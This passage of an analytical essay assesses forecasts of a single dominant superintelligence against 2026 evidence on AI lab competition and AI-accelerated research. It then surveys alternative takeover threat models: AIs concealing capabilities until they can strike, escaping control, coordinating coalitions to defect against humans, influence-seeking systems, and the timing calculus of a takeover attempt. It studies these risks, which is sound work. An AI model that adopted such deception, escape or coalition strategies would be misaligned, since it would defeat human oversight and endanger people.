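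Some members of Grace's group doubted the historical comparison. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with the few bombs it had at first. Lumifer replied that Russia had lost vast territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942 and still recovered, so losing a few cities would not have defeated it. Larks thought the United States would have refused a 50-50 gamble between hegemony and destruction, but that an AI that was not averse to risk might accept one. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same route much harder.

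Fox's other example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replied years afterwards that an AI could find human allies too, and might end up in control after a war between human factions. That is a good reply about how an AI could take over. But Spain's advantage was decisive only in Mexico and Peru, not worldwide, since it remained one European power among several after both conquests.

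### Worlds with several superintelligences

Chapter 11 discusses multipolar outcomes because some people hope that a society of many AIs would keep each one in check, and because such a society might come about without anyone planning it. Bostrom expects it to be "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting".

Bostrom begins with an economy like the one Hanson describes, with cheap digital workers, secure property and little regulation. Because anyone can copy a digital worker, wages fall below what a human needs to live. He compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. But unlike horses, people can own capital. If total income grew far larger and capital's share of it rose from around 30 per cent to nearly all, anyone with even small savings could become very rich. People who owned nothing would depend on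 pensions, charity or taxes.

Such wealth might not last. A population of digital minds could double within minutes and soon use up the available hardware, which would drive most of them back to bare subsistence. Competition might also replace whole minds with specialised modules that trade services. The worst case Bostrom considers, which he calls a "Disneyland without children", is a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

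About a third of the chapter covers ways a multipolar world could still turn into a singleton. One is a second technological leap. Suppose two projects complete the first transition three days apart, and their AIs then do research a thousand times faster than people. The leader's three-day head start is then equivalent to about eight years of human research, so it may complete the next breakthrough before its rival can respond. Bostrom notes that the effect disappears if spying and copying speed up by the same factor.

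Digital minds might also form very large organisations, because the groups of loyal copies Shulman described would avoid the internal conflicts that limit the size of firms and states. Rival powers could unite by treaty. An agency strong enough to enforce a treaty between superintelligences would be a singleton, and Bostrom thinks one might arise "almost immediately". This route, like the political one in his 2006 paper, would not require any project to outgrow the rest.

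Bostrom also makes a weaker argument. Machine intelligence, he says, would change so many of the conditions that determine the size of political units that the resulting uncertainty may itself be a reason to give a singleton more credence. But uncertainty ought to move an estimate towards even odds, so it raises credence only for someone who thought a singleton improbable to begin with. Someone who already thought it more likely than not, as Bostrom did in 2006, ought to give it less credence as a result.

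The chapter ends by returning to "how we could safely keep a single superintelligent AI". Bostrom's stated reason is that a multipolar world would not guarantee a good outcome, would leave the problem of controlling AI unsolved and would add new coordination problems. This is a reason to study control whatever happens, but it does not make a single AI more likely.

### How the odds change between chapters

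Bostrom chooses his qualifying words carefully, as he says in the preface, and they express varying degrees of confidence.

| Chapter | Claim | Bostrom's words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A takeoff, if there is one, will be explosive | "likely" |
| 4 | It will be fast or moderate | "looks more likely" |
| 5 | A leader pulls away late in a moderate takeoff | "a serious possibility" |
| 5 | A superintelligent power uses a decisive advantage to form a singleton | "an increased likelihood" |
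| 6 | The project controlling the first superintelligence has a decisive advantage | "would probably" |
| 8 | The first superintelligence gets a decisive advantage | "might well" |
| 8 | Superintelligence leads to existential catastrophe | "a plausible default outcome" |

The chapter 6 claim is the strongest in the table about a leader's position, and it no longer depends on the speed of the takeoff. In chapter 5, a slow takeoff would make several parallel projects highly likely, so the "would probably" in chapter 6 follows only if a slow takeoff is improbable. Two chapters later, Bostrom words the same conclusion as "might well" and cites chapter 6 as the place where he argued for it.

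A reader can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose someone puts the chance of a fast or moderate takeoff at 70 per cent, the chance that the leader then gains a decisive advantage at 60 per cent, and the chance that the leader then uses it at 70 per cent. The chance of all three is about 29 per cent. The chance of a dominant leader would be somewhat higher, since a slow takeoff could occasionally produce one too. These are not Bostrom's figures, and he never multiplies his own steps together.

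By the five tests, chapter 4 is a forecast about what follows human-level AI. Bostrom gives odds, describes mechanisms and argues that a slow takeoff is improbable, and he does not appeal to the consequences of being wrong. Chapter 5 is a conditional forecast, with separate odds for each takeoff speed. It would still hold if takeoff turned out to be slow, because in that case Bostrom would expect several comparable projects, none with an overwhelming lead.

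In Chapter 6, Bostrom makes an unconditional forecast that the first superintelligence would probably bring a decisive advantage. The AI takeover story that follows is conditional, because he asks the reader to suppose a machine that wants power in a world where it has "as yet no peers". He gives no odds for the story's details and warns against fixing on them. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, reduces this part to the premise that an early superintelligence has the means to bring everything on Earth under its control. The premise as worded there mentions neither the absence of peers nor the speed of takeoff.

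In chapter 8 Bostrom combines the leader's possible advantage with two claims: that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that AIs with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources. He hedges throughout and mentions "loose ends". But in the later chapters on control, he mostly assumes a dominant AI. When he compares AIs that answer questions with AIs that act freely, he treats a world containing other powerful superintelligences as an exception. In chapter 12 he asks how a programmer could give one AI the right goals before it became able to resist.

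These chapters therefore mainly make conditional claims. Bostrom argues in chapter 11 that if there were many AIs, each owner would still face the control problem, but he does not go through his proposals to say which ones depend on a single AI. He also does not defend the single AI as an idealization. He remarks that a singleton's values would settle almost everything after the transition, whereas analyzing a world of several powers would require economics and game theory. This implies that one agent is simpler to think about, but he never gives that as his reason for concentrating on it.

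In the preface, Bostrom writes that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and he adds in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." He thinks the book is likely to be "seriously wrong and misleading", though less so than the alternatives. These warnings are a reason to lower one's confidence in every step, but his forecasts are still predictions rather than mere suppositions, because someone can predict an outcome while admitting that their methods are poor. He also writes in the preface that it looks as though humanity will get only one chance, which fits a world with a single dominant AI far better than one with many.

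The book also gives two practical reasons to consider outcomes that may be improbable. In chapter 1, Bostrom writes that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew it had only "a moderately small probability". This argument from caution concerns the explosion, not the number of AIs it would produce. He does not compare the harm of planning for one dominant AI and getting many with the harm of the opposite mistake.

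Chapter 5 gives the other reason. Bostrom expects that governments would probably watch or nationalise promising projects once prestigious scientists took superintelligence seriously, though he does not rule out that governments would fail to notice at all. Private campaigners would have the most influence if governments remained largely oblivious, or if early campaigning affected how governments became involved. He suggests that campaigners may therefore want to do most of their planning for those cases, even if they think it more probable that governments "end up calling all the shots". Later readers of such plans could easily mistake the choice of scenario for a prediction.

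## Read as a forecast, how has it fared?

The forecast of a single dominant AI combines four claims: AI will improve itself, the change will be fast, the gains will stay inside one project, and the leader will then be able to dominate everyone else. Any of these could be true while the others are false. By November 2026 there was some evidence on self-improvement, speed and the spread of gains, though only for AI as capable as it then was. There was almost none on domination, because no project had a large enough lead to try. Bostrom's broader hypothesis of 2006 is even harder to assess, because it has no deadline and both its supporters and its critics could have expected twenty years without a singleton.

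### How AI became capable

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected wide gaps between AI projects because so much would depend on insight. Today's leading systems are language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text, and developers improved them largely by making them bigger and training them longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train its 2020 model, GPT-3. Its much rougher estimate for xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4, is 5 × 10²⁶, about 1,600 times as many.

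Ideas still mattered. Epoch rates DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, although DeepSeek seems to have used only about a seventh of the computing power. But good ideas usually spread to other developers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Some developers, including DeepSeek, also release *open weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

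A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as *distillation*. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that differently organised AIs would struggle to use one another's improvements, because the weaker model can learn from the stronger one's answers without sharing its design. It is unclear how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation.

In a written discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than the part of his view he feels sure of. But the progress also counts against his account of what would cause rapid gains, because people produced it by adding data and computing power, before AI could do much to redesign itself.

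In the same discussion he distinguished progress from scaling from the runaway improvement he still expected. He had no firm view on how far or how fast scaling would take AI. He was less sure about weaker systems, but he was confident that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann would go on to become superintelligent unless something in its design restrained it. Events since 2008 don't test that claim. His 2008 list of possible futures had already allowed for programmers pushing an AI up to human level, so he did not invent the distinction afterwards to save his theory.

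Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come before hand-coded AI, and that forecast has fared badly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's picture look less likely. The period he gave has not ended, though, since two to six decades from 2008 is 2028 to 2068.

Lenat also expected serious AI projects to translate Cyc's hand-written facts into their own formats and build on them. He was right that AI needed an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong about how it would get it. Language models learned common sense from text that people had written for other purposes, and one such model can write software, explain a contract and work on mathematical problems.

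Hanson has kept his main position. In a 2024 podcast debate, he suggested that human-level AI could be a century away, judging by how slowly machines take over people's jobs. He still expected a future jump in growth, which might cut the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to two months. He also argued that it is hard for a small part of the world to grow faster than the whole, and that the spread of innovations matters more than their invention. In his view, language models are not yet the event he and Yudkowsky argued about. But jobs are a late indicator, because AI could transform research inside a few companies, where a takeoff would start, well before it replaced many workers elsewhere.

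### How long the leaders stay ahead

The claim that gains will stay in one project is the easiest of the four to check against current events. Epoch combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how long each leading model since GPT-4 kept the highest score. GPT-4 led for almost a year. Seventeen other models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. These were the five longest leads:

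| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |

The count exaggerates how often the lead passed between companies, because it includes times when a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini in first place, for example, so the company led for 194 days without a break. Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. In Epoch's mid-2026 figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an uncertainty of several points in each score.

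The competition stayed close through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. But Google's model scored higher on one benchmark of automated work, according to Anthropic's own figures.

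Developers of open-weight models are further behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured their lag in May 2026 for Epoch AI. For each day since the start of January, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score higher than the older leader rather than just not significantly lower. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

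The true lag is probably longer. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. *how far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI development, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" and most likely to stay close in coding.

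A lag of seven or eight months is long if AI is changing quickly. But if the gains stayed inside the leading projects, the lag should grow year after year. Two analyses of different periods show a rise from three months to four, which is weak evidence that it is growing.

Abilities with military uses have spread too. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch researchers gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, the security fixes for the Firefox browser. An attacker can study such fixes before they reach users to find the flaws they repair. GLM 5.3 did this without human help and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get it to do the same with Chrome. Such attacks used to require scarce expertise or special access to the most advanced models. A project that hoped to dominate others by hacking would need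 an ability that its rivals could neither match nor defend against, and this one is already cheap.

The leaders still depend on the rest of the economy, as Hanson expected. Even Google, which has its own AI chips, relies on the chipmaker Broadcom to produce them. The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each year has grown by a factor of about two and a half annually since 2024, and no AI developer could achieve that alone. In 2008, Yudkowsky made self-sufficiency a condition for pulling ahead of everyone else, and nobody has met it.

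So far, Hanson has the better record on how gains spread. He guessed that the first team to emulate a brain would be not much more than a year ahead of the others, and the longest lead any developer of language models has held is roughly a year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's case depended on AI taking over the thinking that improves AI. The best outside evidence on whether this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

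Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests use tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

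METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but did not think they could explain why it lasted. Readers cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

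Bostrom's *crossover*, the point at which an AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, is one way to gauge how far the process has gone. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, AI contributed 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38 per cent. At the top of METR's interval, AI's share would be 51 per cent. This crude calculation leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, which would raise the share, and the work of chipmakers and other outsiders, which would lower it. It suggests that AI had not reached the crossover by late 2026 but may have been close.

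In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported much larger effects, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. There is reason to distrust such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey was of little use as evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

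Even if the employees were right, the company's progress would not necessarily speed up twelvefold. Suppose AI makes 52 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The whole job goes 1/(0.48 + 0.52/12), or about 1.9, times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only about 2.1 times as fast, because the other 48 per cent would take as long as before. Further acceleration would depend on AI taking over that remaining work, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, and some signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute more.

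Others at the companies say that research by AI alone is still to come. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

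This fits Paul Christiano's prediction, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. At Anthropic, AI seems to have spent at least a year being useful but not sufficient. Yudkowsky's theory allows for such a period, because a process below his threshold can still give some return on each improvement. But the period gives rivals and governments a warning, and Hanson's doubts in 2008 were partly about a jump without warning.

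### One step up, or a runaway process?

A lasting doubling of speed would be important, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. Ten years' worth of progress at the old rate would take five.

Alternatively, each gain in AI could speed up the next. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose its pace doubles again each time it completes another two years' worth. The next stage takes a year, the one after it six months and the one after that three months. The total time never reaches two years, however many stages there are. As in Bostrom's own formula, physical limits would stop the doubling long before progress became infinite.

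In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes seriously the possibility that this acceleration will compound. If it does, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic defines this threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, with automated research as a plausible cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

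It is not yet clear from the data whether the acceleration was a single step or the start of a runaway process. METR observed one change in slope, with a wide margin of error. Its view that AI's share of the acceleration grew over the year is some evidence of compounding, but that view rests largely on non-public material. Fable 5.2 also scored above the earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is "just one data point".

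Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. A four-year doubling would need growth of 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling 100 per cent. Neither appears close, so the test has no result yet. Yudkowsky doubted that it would ever produce one, because regulators could delay useful products and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to act. He may be right, but then slow growth would not be evidence against a fast takeoff, which would remove one of the few public measures for judging his forecast before the takeoff was over.

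### What kind of lead would support the forecast

Both Hanson and Yudkowsky could have predicted a close race between developers, like today's, for the period before AI does most AI research. People still do much of the work, and they read each other's papers, change employers and buy similar chips. The forecast of a single winner concerns a later period, when the leader's AI does the work and the leader need not share the results. Small gaps between developers in 2026 therefore do not refute that forecast.

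Short leads make it harder for one project to gain an overwhelming advantage. A project that enters a takeoff seven weeks ahead, the median time at the top of Epoch's index, can gain one only if the takeoff is very fast or its rivals fall further behind. In 2008 people could still imagine a project with a brilliant idea starting years ahead of everyone else. That now looks unlikely among the leading companies.

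Anthropic said the redactions in METR's assessment removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish similarly wrote that publishing what drives the acceleration risked giving others a roadmap. If he is right, rivals could use Anthropic's methods, contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation that AI projects would have little to learn from each other. But a company can also keep such methods secret. AI would then look more like Yudkowsky's "somewhat steep" landscape, in which secrecy decides whether anyone pulls ahead, than like the cliffs he expected.

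A gap would support the forecast only if it kept growing when measured in time, not just in index points. If Anthropic continued at 1.9 times the old pace while an equally advanced rival stayed at the old pace, then after one year the rival would need about 11 months to reach the level Anthropic had already reached, and after two years it would need almost 22 months. If the rival sped up by the same amount, the delay would not grow, even as both developers' scores rose.

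The public record does not show such a divergence. A year after Anthropic's acceleration began, Google and OpenAI were releasing competing flagship models within days of Anthropic's. But public models may be a poor guide to what the companies have internally. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. One of them finished training in July and was still unreleased more than three months later, when METR published its findings in early November. That is about twice the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's public index. Anthropic's rivals may also have unreleased models.

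The cause of a growing gap would also matter. A company might pull ahead because it bought more chips or because a government shut down its competitors, and neither would confirm Yudkowsky's theory. Confirming it would require a lead that grows because the leader's AI is improving itself, and that rivals cannot close by copying, spying or spending more. Even then, the leader would have to overpower states and armies as well as other AI companies to dominate the world.

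If AI did most of the research at several companies for a year or two and they still remained within a few months of each other, that would be strong evidence against the forecast that self-improvement naturally produces one winner. METR has studied only Anthropic in this depth. Without a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, outsiders can't tell whether the acceleration is giving one company a lead or helping the leading companies by similar amounts.

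## Does the case for AI risk need a lone dominant agent?

If the leading AI companies stay within a few months of one another and no system ever outgrows the rest, the forecast of a lone dominant agent will be wrong, but people might still have good reason to fear AI. The central worry is that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend could kill people on a vast scale or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Since 2016 several writers have argued for some version of this while giving up different parts of the older account of AI risk, so evidence against one of their arguments may not affect the others.

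### 1. Dominance without a fast takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from an objection he had heard several times. Critics said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had pictured one project's AI going through an intelligence explosion by itself. The critics thought this very unrealistic, because technology rarely advances in jumps and no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world. They thought AI would more probably spread as industry did, through trade and theft, and that weaker parties would band together against the leader.

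People who said this often cited Paul Christiano. Kokotajlo had just heard Christiano predict a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted the prediction for the sake of argument, but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

His evidence was how quickly armies used to go out of date. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He estimated that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points since the Industrial Revolution began, but no country ever got that far ahead. If progress is ten times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it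 is a hundred times faster, about four months should be.

Kokotajlo then explained how a project might get such a lead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. In his simple model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries or keep them secret. Every project can use what the others publish, so the one with the most secrets has the most to work with. He expected leaks and spying to increase far less than the pace of research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. He also thought a company could go for years without selling anything. The AI company DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money.

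He imagined the leading companies going quiet and a one-year lead narrowing to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is ten to a hundred times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. The leader would have the 30 years he asks for only if progress were at least sixty times as fast.

Readers challenged the history and the economics. One argued that the German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe first, and later acknowledged that he might be wrong. Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure applied to great powers, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year would have to double nearly 17 times to match the rest of the world.

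Christiano objected that a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research, so a company that hoards its technology should fall behind. If the backers of a secretive project have a fixed fortune while the economy doubles every year, after three years their share of the world's wealth is an eighth of what it was. A company could avoid falling behind by selling the use of its AI while keeping the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine, or a government could fund a secret project by taxing everyone else's growth.

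Kokotajlo anticipated an objection about coalitions. He thought rivals would find it harder to pool AI research than to join a trade embargo, and he added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. The second point makes his claim much easier to satisfy, because it counts even an alliance like the one that won the Second World War as a single project.

Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection. "My original argument was wrong", he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas, which is the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks, with a lead in time, which is how long the follower needs to catch up. A lead in time shrinks whenever everyone speeds up.

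For example, suppose projects gain 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ahead, which is a three-year lead. If the pace then rises tenfold, the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 from public research and 100 of its own. The follower gets the same 900 and finds 90 more. After three years the leader is 330 ideas ahead, but the follower could gain that many in four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

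A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". The distinction makes little difference in this example, because finding 330 ideas at the old pace took about three years, still far short of 30 years.

Kokotajlo still thought a single winner was possible. He thought one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if about 30 per cent of the research that mattered took place inside it. He learned that Christiano had ruled out such a lead for something as small as a company, but not for a major country. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than war, probably after AIs had taken over the company.

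Kokotajlo keeps the decisive advantage and the single winner from the early texts but drops the idea that takeoff would last only days. By his own later account, however, a single winner becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is spread across the economy. Hanson had argued much the same in 2008.

### 2. Less than dominance

An AI could do enormous harm without being able to rule the world. Kaj Sotala, who wrote on AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, came to this view in stages. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala 2016) still involves AIs gaining a decisive advantage, but it describes four ways this could happen. In one, AIs make up a growing share of the economy and people have ever more reason to hand control to them. Sotala noted that the routes can combine, since an AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to gain much more.

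Two years later, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) set a lower threshold. He defines a *major strategic advantage* as one large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning at least ten million deaths. In the full argument, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) points out that an AI that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would never have had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it would not have ruled anything. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler might also have to withstand every later attack.

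On this view an AI needs only what Sotala calls *crucial capabilities*, such as skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, rather than superintelligence in every field. How much skill it needs depends on the defences it faces. Even human intelligence can be enough in some positions, because whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

Rivals make this kind of danger worse. In the usual story, an AI that means to take over behaves well until it is sure of winning, but Sotala argues that waiting is too risky for an AI with competitors. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of success if it acts now, and a 30 per cent chance if it prepares for a year and no rival moves first. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of moving first, waiting gives it only a 6 per cent chance, so it should act now. It will probably fail, but a failed attempt could still kill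 millions of people. Waiting is better only if a rival's chance of moving first is below two thirds.

Sotala combines these possibilities into four example scenarios:

| Scenario | AIs | Advantage | How they gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | One | Decisive | An intelligence explosion, followed by escape |
| The gradual takeover | Many | Major | People hand over functions because it pays |
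| The wars of the desperate AIs | Many | Major | They escape and use a few dangerous abilities |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | One | Decisive | A company follows its AI adviser's plans until it dominates the world |

Only one of the four involves an intelligence explosion. Sotala argues more broadly that a case for risk built on one detailed story is easy to attack, whereas a claim of the form "A or B or C" is true if any of its parts is true. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one occurs. But the routes are probably not independent. If they all require AI with harmful goals, and there is only a 20 per cent chance that anyone builds it, adding routes cannot raise the total above 20 per cent.

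Sotala's argument keeps the early texts' idea of an AI that turns against people, but it doesn't require superintelligence, world domination or a single system. Its conclusion is also weaker, since ten million deaths would be a horror but not the end of humanity. Sotala argues that one catastrophe could weaken institutions and make a worse one more likely. This is plausible, but it is a further claim about politics, though Bostrom noted in 2006 that states created new institutions after the world wars.

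### 3. Many systems and a gradual loss of control

Christiano made the best-known case against expecting a single winner, and later described how things could go badly without one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) describes the old dispute as one between expecting a breakthrough inside a small group and expecting a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and he expects the acceleration. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the economy and the balance of military power.

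A single AI would have little chance of taking over the world alone. If a team can raise enough money to train an AI that could do so, another team could have spent half as much six months earlier on one that would merely transform the world. The earlier team would have had six months of enormous profits, and might also have gained enough military advantage to take the later team's property.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky denied that a slightly worse system has only a slightly smaller effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and did a tenth of the business. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it might be caught, while one that could hide everything would strike. Christiano replied that if an AI could take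 off in a day, one that could take off in a month would have existed years earlier and taken off first.

Their exchange was mostly about whether a single AI could surprise the world. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano considers what could go wrong if none did. He says failure will probably not look like the stock image of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he tells a different story in two parts.

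In the first part, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A hospital, for example, wants healthy patients, but it can easily measure the length of its waiting list. An AI told to shorten the list might make it harder to join. People can usually spot such tricks and correct them. If AI pursued measurable targets throughout the economy, and did it too well for people to follow what it was doing, the gap between the targets and what people wanted might keep growing. Christiano calls this a slow-rolling catastrophe.

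In the second part, training, like competition among firms or organisms, produces some patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. These patterns can come to dominate what a system does and then cause a sudden breakdown.

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a reason to doubt that having many AIs keep one another in check would help people for long. AI systems would be very numerous, think very quickly and know far more than any person about the fields they worked in. People might even leave it to AI to understand a field well enough to use AI in it. People would then have trouble judging whether the systems were checking each other.

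Readers have disagreed about how far these AIs are agents with aims of their own. One discussion is titled *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. A participant there objects to calling them "enemy AIs", since an AI could harm people merely because they were in its way, and prefers Christiano's own phrase, "influence-seeking". The slow catastrophe could turn into the sudden one if the systems in both parts have aims, but people might still recover by choosing better targets if the systems in the first part only follow bad ones.

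The possibility that AI could leave humans permanently powerless has since become a separate category of risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier classifications, including one that divides existential risks from AI into "decisive" and "accumulative".

Christiano shares the early writers' worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals and their fear of permanent loss, but he describes a path to that loss without a single agent or a decisive advantage, and with much less surprise. He expected AI to visibly transform the world for a few years before it became uncontrollable, and thought people could easily waste that time. Anyone who finds his account convincing therefore has to explain why people would not use those years, which was unnecessary when the takeover was assumed to be sudden.

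### 4. Many AIs on one side

AIs could also defeat humanity together without any of them being much stronger than the others. In the comments on his *Review*, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems deciding that it is time to defect and forming a coalition "in which AIs call the shots instead of humans". He compares this to a coup or a revolution, and thinks the second part of Christiano's story may amount to the same thing.

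*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* examines AI trained on a wide range of tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. It argues that if companies race to build ever more powerful models this way and take no specific precautions, the most likely result is "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". The danger would come from the training method, which several companies could use at once, so the takeover need not involve a single dominant AI.

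Suppose a hundred AI systems each control 1 per cent of the world's military and economic power. None would have a decisive advantage alone, but eighty acting together would. They would need to find one another, agree on a plan and trust one another to keep to it afterwards. Human conspirators often fail at this, and Hanson doubted that even copies of one person would stay loyal to each other.

Similar training might make it easier for several AIs to turn on their owners together. If ten AIs are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so on a given day, the chance that all ten do so that day is one in ten billion. If all ten are copies of one model in the same situation, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. This argument therefore depends on how alike the AIs are and whether they can recognise a shared opportunity.

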